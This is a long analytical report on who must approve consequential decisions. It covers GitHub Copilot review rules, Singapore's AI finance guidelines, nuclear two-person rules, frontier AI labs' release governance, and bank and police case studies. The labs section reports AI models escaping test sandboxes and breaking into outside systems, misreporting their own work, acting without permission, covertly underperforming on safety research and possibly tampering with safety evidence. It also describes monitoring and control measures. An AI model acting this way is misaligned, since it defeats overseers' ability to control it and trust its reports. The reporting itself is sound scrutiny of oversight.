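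GitHub closes this loophole by not counting the approval of whoever gave Copilot the task. At least two people therefore have to be involved, which is close to SLSA's rule.

This protection works only if the platform records who assigned the work. If Dana ran a different company's agent through a separate bot account, GitHub might treat Dana and the bot as unrelated users. Simon and Zurko's warning about people with several accounts applies here.

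GitHub's rules on whether Copilot's own review counts have changed within about a year. According to documentation from 2025, Copilot always left a comment and never an approval. Now its approval counts if administrators turn on an option that GitHub offers as a public preview, though an enterprise can block the option for all its projects. A project could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the code that handles payments. If someone adds to a change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

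In August 2026, a few days before it introduced counted approvals, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Together, the two features could reopen the loophole. If Dana asks Copilot to write a change, Copilot's approval could meet the requirement that Dana's could not. GitHub's announcement of counted approvals mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote, and unless GitHub applies one, Dana would again be the only person involved. Administrators can prevent this by requiring two approvals, so that at least one comes from a person other than Dana, or by leaving counted approvals off.

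An AI reviewer can also become an author during a review. When Copilot comments on a change, the developer can click a button to have Copilot's coding agent fix the problem in the same change. If Copilot then reviews the new version, it is checking a fix that it proposed and made.

GitHub's rules apply only to projects on the platform that choose to require approvals, and administrators can let some users bypass them. Where the rules apply, the software enforces them, so nobody has to remember that Dana's approval doesn't count. A hospital has to rely on its nurses to follow the policy.

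### Singapore's rules for AI in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the governance expectations. The guidelines come fully into force a year later, including controls such as testing and human oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions need not set up a special AI committee if an existing body can do the job.

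The guidelines focus on who is responsible rather than how many people approve. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution must keep an inventory of its AI uses and the people accountable for them. A bank remains accountable even if another company built the AI. Controls should match the risk, so AI that helps decide who gets credit needs closer scrutiny than AI that proofreads emails.

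Earlier advice from MAS distinguished more sharply between kinds of review. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 paper in which MAS recommended independent validation of higher-risk AI before a bank uses it. For lower-risk AI, most banks relied on peer review. Both kinds of review concern whether to adopt an AI system, and each review may cover thousands of later decisions that the system makes or influences.

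For AI agents that act on their own, MAS and a group of financial firms published a framework in July 2026 called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). It puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision to do something, such as make a payment, and the system that carries it out. Fintech News Singapore describes how the checkpoint looks at the agent's identity, the authority it holds, the institution's controls and its risk limits. The software then does one of four things:

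1. It approves the action for automatic execution.
2. It lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring.
3. It sends the action to a person for review.
4. It rejects the action.

In the first two cases, the software is the only approver. This separates duties, because the agent cannot both propose and authorise a payment, but it does not necessarily add a second judgment. If an agent misreads an invoice and proposes to pay the wrong supplier, the payment will still pass as long as the amount is within the agent's limit and the supplier is on the approved list. The software checks only whether the agent is allowed to make such a payment, much as a clerk in Clark and Wilson's example could match the paperwork without looking at the goods.

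A bank can install the checkpoint by having the agent record each proposed action or by using a gateway to intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway seems safer against an agent that misreports its actions, because it captures the request itself.

SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a prediction of future rules. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. IMDA, Singapore's digital development authority, has a more general framework for agents. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Few of the other rules mention such audits.

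An international standard may eventually call for more than one approver. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has consulted on controls for AI. According to a response by Certavixx Technologies, the board's report includes dual authorisation for financial transactions among its controls for AI agents.

### The nuclear two-person rule

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons covers turning launch keys and working on the weapons or their critical components. No one may be alone with a weapon or its critical components. Both people must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to notice at once if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. This is stricter than NIST's requirement because the second person's presence alone is not enough.

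The rule binds military personnel and contractors but not the president, who can make the most serious decision in the system, to use nuclear weapons, without anyone else's approval. Advisers may object, but they have no vote. The people who carry out the order, however, work under some of the strictest two-person rules anywhere.

Governments' commitments on AI address a different danger, that AI rather than people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The US nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive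 human action to carry out the president's decision.

The first two commitments are political statements, and the third is a policy statement rather than a detailed prohibition. All three keep a person in the process, but none requires two people to make the decision or stops an AI from analysing the warning data that reaches the president. If that analysis is wrong, the person deciding could repeat the AI's mistake. The EU's AI Act does not address this, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

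### How the rules compare

| Rule | People required | Independence required | May AI count? | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14(5) | Two | "Separate" verification, undefined | No | Policing, migration, borders and asylum, where a law finds it disproportionate |
| Rest of EU Article 14 | No set number | None between overseers | No | High-risk systems only |
| NIST AC-5 | Different people for conflicting duties | Separate duties, not separate judgments | Not addressed | Organisation chooses the duties |
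| NIST AC-3(2) | Two | None; rotation suggested | Probably not | Organisation chooses the commands |
| SLSA source level 4 | Two, including the author | Different people | No | Voluntary |
| GitHub required approvals | Project decides | Author and person who assigned Copilot don't count | Yes, if enabled | Administrators can allow bypasses |
| MAS guidelines | No set number | Depends on risk | People stay accountable | Simpler policies for low-impact uses |
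| SAFR | None for automatic approvals | Checkpoint separate from agent | Software can approve | Voluntary; institution sets limits |
| US nuclear two-person rule | Two | Each must be able to detect a wrong step | No | Does not cover the president's decision |

None of these rules clearly requires each person to record a judgment before seeing the other's. An organisation that wants independent judgment has to add that requirement itself.

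A rule is good evidence that a duty exists, and sometimes of who can be punished for neglecting it, but not that the duty prevents errors. The EU's two-person rule has no track record because it does not apply until late 2027. Even a log recording that two people verified every match would establish only that an organisation followed the procedure.

Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should measure where human checks catch serious problems, where they change an action and where they only add delay. Companies that sell technology to banks benefit from fewer human checks, but the proposal would also show where banks have wrongly removed checks.

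### Should an AI's approval count?

The main practical argument for letting an AI approve is that human attention is scarce. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. A commentary published by Singapore Law Watch warns that people who receive hundreds of approval requests a day will click "approve" without thinking. The warning fits what He and colleagues observed when the number of code changes tripled. If AI approves small, reversible changes, people have more time for serious ones.

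An AI is also hard to pressure in some of the ways that affect people. A junior reviewer may give in when a senior colleague insists. Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds and does not process replies to its comments, so an author cannot persuade it to approve, but also cannot explain to it why an objection is mistaken.

The argument from accountability is that whoever approves a decision should be able to answer for it. A person who signs can be asked for reasons and may lose a job or a professional licence, which gives them a motive to read carefully. An AI has no job or licence to lose. One reply is that accountability does not require a signature on every decision. The administrator who lets Copilot approve documentation changes can answer for that choice and withdraw the permission if too many bad changes get through.

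That reply is convincing for frequent decisions, where a poor record soon becomes visible. It is much weaker for the mosquito agency, which makes two grave decisions a year. The official who gave the AI a vote would have no track record to judge it by, and may know nothing about the island or the insects. Someone who has examined the case should therefore sign.

But signing an analysis does not make someone a good checker. A person who had no time or expertise to check it may only be taking the blame for the AI's mistake. Accountability is a reason to have a human approver, but it does not mean that a human would catch more errors than an AI.

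Whether a colleague or an AI would catch more as second reviewer depends on what the first reviewer misses. Suppose the first reviewer lets through 10% of bad proposals, and the second could be a colleague who also misses 10% overall or an AI that misses only 7%. If the colleague misses 40% of the bad proposals that got past the first reviewer, the pair lets through 4% of all bad proposals. If the AI misses 60% of them, because the first reviewer relied on a similar model, the pair lets through 6%. The AI is then the worse choice of second reviewer, even though it misses fewer bad proposals overall. In the Stockholm screening trial, however, one radiologist with an AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did.

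An AI approver may therefore be more accurate than a human one in some settings. For irreversible decisions, though, an organisation can keep its human approvals and add an AI that can only raise objections. The case for replacing a person is strongest where decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and where the organisation has measured which errors the AI and its staff share.

Organisations should also check the wording of their existing rules. Article 14(5) requires a number of people, but GitHub's setting requires only a number of approvals. A company whose policy requires "two approvals" probably meant two people. If an administrator lets Copilot's approval count, one person's approval may be enough to satisfy the policy, even though nobody has amended it.

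## Company documents: how frontier AI developers approve training and release

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, have to decide when to train a model further, let their own staff use it and release it. The leading developers have published policies that specify who assesses the dangers and who may decide to go ahead. Most of these policies give the decision to a few executives and make almost everyone else an adviser. The policies are good evidence of who holds the power, but outsiders can judge how carefully executives use it only from the few decisions that have become public.

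### Anthropic: two executives decide

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe and whether their benefits justify the risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the report goes through four steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
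2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether training or release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

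The directors therefore learn of the staff's criticisms only after the executives have decided. The two executives' approval resembles dual authorization, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them and does not require them to form their views separately.

The procedure is stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models pose the same risk anyway. Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, they may all release models that none of them would have released alone. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The word "major" weakens this rule, because the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. One of the two executives whose power the rule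 limits can therefore influence whether it applies.

A Risk Report covers many models, and Anthropic does not have to write a new one for each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If only staff use the model, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. In the next full report, the company must explain how it decided to deploy such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since.

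Outside reviewers can influence these decisions but have no vote. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that outside researchers could not judge the conclusions. A declaration by any one of the CEO, the officer, the Board or the Trust is enough to establish that a report omits that much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

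The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have about 30 days to publish their opinion. But they get it at about the same time as the Board, normally after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

### OpenAI: advice that leadership can reject

OpenAI assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. The group judges from the results whether a model has reached the "High" level of ability or the more dangerous "Critical" level. If it has, the group also examines a report on the safeguards, and then recommends release, further tests or stronger protection.

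The recommendation goes to leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The framework sets no voting threshold, so in principle the chair could recommend a release that most members oppose.

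The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the Board can reverse them. Even a late reversal can help if the model runs on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can switch the model off, but doing so cannot undo a cyberattack the model has already carried out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California law and an EU code of practice, relies on the same rules for deployment decisions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

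OpenAI has since described safety reviews that begin long before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, practical use by staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The early reviews matter because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

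OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Board committee, which does not establish whether the group reviews every determination.

OpenAI has proposed stricter approvals for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the approvers in the guidelines are the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If all three must agree, any one of them can stop a run.

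The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", where people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. This is like asking each member of the mosquito panel to list what might go wrong before anyone votes. Mowshowitz would add the Board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that no single level of management holds all the power. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration, and the guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

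### Google DeepMind, Meta and the four companies compared

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, whose policies set capability thresholds.

Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind makes a model that reaches a "critical capability level" generally available only after a corporate governance body has found its safety case adequate. The framework gives DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. On paper, the body's refusal is binding, but its members work for the company whose model they are judging.

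Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's arrangement. Specialists from several fields review the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards.

| Decision | Who advises | Whose decision is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Staff, outside experts, external reviewers | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
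| Anthropic: report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The same | CEO, officer, Board and Trust |
| OpenAI: release | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or delegate; the Board can reverse |
| OpenAI: frontier training, under the 2026 guidelines | Staff who write dissents | Research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist |
| Google DeepMind: model at a critical capability level | Staff who prepare the safety case | A company council |
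| Meta: release | Specialist reviewers | A leadership team |

### A test that went around the board

Even a committee whose decisions are binding can protect only against decisions that are submitted to it. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such models first, but it had not reviewed this test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account but later confirmed that the test had gone ahead without the board's review.

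The board's voting rule made no difference, because the people running the test could switch the model on without the board's approval. A technical barrier might have helped. GitHub can block a change from being merged until it is approved, and a developer could similarly configure its servers not to run a new model for outside users until the safety board has signed the release electronically.

### Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

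OpenAI stopped work on its own models several times in 2026. That summer it took an internal model offline to build new safeguards, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Among other incidents, the model had found a way onto the internet and posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, and kept its largest planned run on hold afterwards. The reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that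 level.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is firmer than a rule about who gives advice, but OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are adequate. In August, some Astra training and tests already met the new standards, while many other jobs had to wait.

OpenAI's reasons for the August pause are clearer than who ordered it. CEO Sam Altman said the company had acted because its models' abilities were advancing faster, and linked the decision to its commitment to intervene when those abilities outpace safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements. These statements show that senior executives supported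 the pause, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it.

A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the company's most capable models, after an AI agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Later that month the company also dropped its plan to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It was not always truthful with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe.

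The process worked to the extent that researchers found a problem and the company did not release the model. But Jain's explanation leaves unclear whether leadership followed the advisory group, overruled it or decided before it met. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers have little use for an assistant that misreports its own work, so safety and commercial interest both favored withholding the model. OpenAI could also reuse the underlying model for further training. The case is therefore weak evidence of what leadership would do if a model were dangerous to the public but very attractive to customers.

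It also gives little idea of how bad a model has to be before OpenAI holds it back. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra despite that model's tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The two faults may differ greatly in severity. Before testing its next model, OpenAI could publish the level of deception at which it would refuse a release. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept to that limit.

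OpenAI's monitoring of models in training makes it easier to stop an activity than to start one. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to persuade the CEO first. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

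### How AI enters the evidence

The experts, executives and directors in these procedures rely largely on the same evidence, and AI now gathers and filters much of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known faults, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Warnings from training inform decisions about whether to continue a run. Help Net Security reports that classifiers in the monitoring system inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to "automated investigators", which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff handle the likely violations that remain, so they depend on the software not to dismiss real ones.

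Anthropic warns in its policy that models AI companies use widely in their own work could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and "the evidence used to assess their safety". Once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and consider that AI may have tampered with much of that evidence. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

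A model could do this in less conspicuous ways than a break-in. Transformer suggests it might alter a few numbers, hide inconvenient results or nudge researchers towards dead ends. The opportunities are growing, since Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

Evidence can also mislead without deliberate deception by a model. For example, GPT-6 Astra's covertly weaker work on safety research could leave gaps in a risk assessment. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made the models look worse than they were, whereas the usual fear is that tests make models look better. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help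 a company choose the safer of two models, but is less reliable for deciding whether either is safe enough to release.

Anthropic's Board and Trust have different interests, so when both must approve a report, they may well reject a self-serving argument about competitors. But if the report omits a failed test, all four approvers could miss it unless one of them has someone check the original test records.

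Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models. If one Claude model searches the logs of another, it may overlook the same problems the other did. The company could have a different developer's model search a sample, though it may be reluctant to show its logs to a competitor's system. It could also have staff read some logs chosen at random, including ones the AI classified as harmless.

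### When staff opinion decides whether a model crossed a line

Some thresholds are so hard to test that Anthropic has surveyed its own staff. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought it could, according to the system card, the safety documentation that accompanies a release.

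The people surveyed had used the model in their own work, which gave them evidence that a standard test would miss. But there were only 16 of them. If one in six of the company's researchers had held the opposite view, a random sample of that size would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also all worked for the company, which had an interest in the answer.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on those judgments alone. This is a sensible response to that uncertainty, because the company writes the report even if it believes the model has not crossed the threshold.

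Anthropic has since redefined the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The second test requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, and well-informed people could disagree widely about that. A staff survey on this question would be more useful if it asked people for their estimates and reasons rather than a yes or no, because executives could then see the range of opinion and examine the outliers.

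### Two people to reach the weights

The companies use strict separation of duties to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to end standing access to its model weights. Employees would get temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware security device and obtaining approval. The company would also require several parties to authorise access and require reviews of changes to its production code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights. It does not specify that the parties must be people, so a strict reader might want OpenAI to rule out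 AI agents.

Like other two-person rules, this one can fail if two employees collude or a state pressures both of them. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard at the time had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at that level did not depend on theft.

For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to stop even insiders with the highest access from using a model to cause a catastrophe. The policy explicitly includes the company's CEO. No one could then misuse the model alone, but at most of these companies a single executive or a small group could still approve its release.

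### The dispute over independence

Critics object that the people who judge safety at these companies depend on the people who want to release the models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has called on OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Even if the group's decisions were binding, it would not be fully independent, because leadership appoints its members and could replace them after a year. Longer terms or appointment by the Board would address that.

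OpenAI has moved its safety work closer to its research. In July 2026 its safety teams began reporting to Glaese, who took charge of both safety and research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Research chief Mark Chen explained that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that research leaders for each risk reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

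Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* describes a trade-off between embedding safety researchers with developers and keeping them in a separate team. Embedded researchers can find a problem before the important design choices are fixed, while a separate team can resist pressure to release. A company can get both benefits if embedded researchers help build the model and someone outside their chain of command judges the result.

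Outside evaluators could do the judging. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The main advantage is that the assessors can consult original records and need not rely on the company's summary.

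OpenAI limits what embedded evaluators can see and publish, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

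METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's safety tests, but cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group. Von Arx objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the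 relationships. Slack messages would be especially useful for checking whether staff had doubts that never reached the official report.

Anthropic's arrangement appears broader. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

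None of these arrangements gives an outsider power to stop a release. Publishing a report can still influence executives who expect to defend their decision, especially if it appears before they decide. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a further assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions, something OpenAI's policies do not specify.

### Three dismissals

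On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

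The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect confidential information and can also use that reason to punish an inconvenient employee. Either way, colleagues who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to be more cautious. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, an advisory group could receive fewer objections even if its members and rules stayed the same.

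David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major releases, also resigned in protest at about the same time, but for a broader reason. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's view that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to include their culture as well as rules and laws. This is one person's judgment, but Robinson had seen the evidence behind the reports that outsiders rely on.

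Written protections for dissent can help. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, and they must be able to report to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, staff must be able to send it to a Board member. The policy also forbids retaliation and bans contracts that would prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise a concern about a possible violation, but an employee who thinks executives have misjudged a risk may have no violation to report. The dissents described in OpenAI's training guidelines would fill that gap if executives had to read them before deciding.

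### The case for letting executives decide

The companies' main arguments are speed and clear responsibility. Someone must be able to act at once if a model starts attacking outside systems, and OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. Executives can also impose measures that a committee might hesitate to impose, such as the August restrictions, which caused significant expense and delay to OpenAI's research. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold to account than a large committee.

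Refusing a release can also do harm. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. If this is right, a false rejection is more harmful than it looks, which favours a lower approval threshold. But a company that profits from release has an incentive to accept this argument. Anthropic recognises this danger, since it requires more approvals when a decision relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

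The need to act quickly is a better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person release it, since a release can usually wait a week for a second approval. OpenAI could keep the CEO's power to halt training at any time and still require the Safety Advisory Group's approval before releasing a Critical model to customers. The CEO would remain responsible for every release, and the group would be accountable for its refusals.

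A smaller change would leave the final decision with executives but require them to give the Board their reasons before going ahead against the group's advice. The Board could then reverse the decision before it took effect. Executives would also have to publish the number of such cases each year.

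## Case reports: wrong decisions that several people approved

When a decision goes badly wrong, a lawsuit or an inquiry sometimes establishes who approved it and what each person had seen. Courts examined a mistaken bank payment and a wrongful arrest in Detroit, so the records of both are detailed. Much less is publicly known about military targeting, because armed forces keep most of the evidence secret.

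### Citibank and the Revlon loan

In August 2020, Citibank was passing on payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to the lenders of a $1.8 billion loan. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. According to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage (2022), it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, all the outstanding principal, which Revlon did not have to repay until 2023.

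Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the case, explained the error in a 2021 decision. In Citibank's software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Diverting it meant changing three settings, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but the staff changed only "principal".

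Citibank's "six-eye" rule required three people to approve the payment. A contractor in India entered it. A second contractor checked the entry and emailed a Citibank manager in Delaware for final approval, explaining that the principal would go to the wash account. The manager replied that it looked good. All three believed that one setting was enough to send the principal there, although the bank's written instructions said otherwise. The software then warned that money was about to leave the bank, but did not state the amount. The warning was no surprise, because the interest was supposed to leave.

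The three people shared an error, and no AI was involved. They need not have been careless, because someone with the same mistaken belief would still have approved the payment after studying the screen for an hour. The manager's check was also primed, like that of a nurse who hears the dose before working it out. A fourth and fifth approver from the same team would probably have helped little. It would have helped more if one approver had ignored the settings and checked only how much money would leave the bank, which was over 100 times the expected figure.

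The rule protected Citibank against theft, since a dishonest employee would have needed two accomplices, but it was a much weaker check on whether the staff understood their software.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million, but some lenders refused to return the rest. Furman ruled that they could keep it, partly because they had reason to think the payment was deliberate. It matched what they were owed to the cent, and so large an error by a sophisticated bank seemed almost unbelievable. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022 (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022). By that December the bank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

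### How Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff

The Detroit Police Department's policy directive *Facial Recognition* (2019) requires an examiner who finds a possible face-recognition match to have at least one other examiner and a supervisor corroborate it, and all of them must sign. A corroborated match is still only a lead, and the investigator must look for further evidence.

That requirement was in force in February 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had no part in. The victim had met a woman who seemed to be working with the carjacker, and a petrol station's camera had filmed a woman returning the victim's stolen phone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) traces how an image from that video led to an arrest warrant.

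| Who | What they did | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Chose Woodruff from 73 candidates that the software returned | An image from the video and police photos |
| Crime analyst | Reviewed the choice | The investigator's candidate |
| Unit manager | Confirmed it | The same candidate, now with two supporters |
| Victim | Picked Woodruff from a photo lineup | Memory and six photos |
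| Police captain | Approved the warrant request | The investigating officer's written account |
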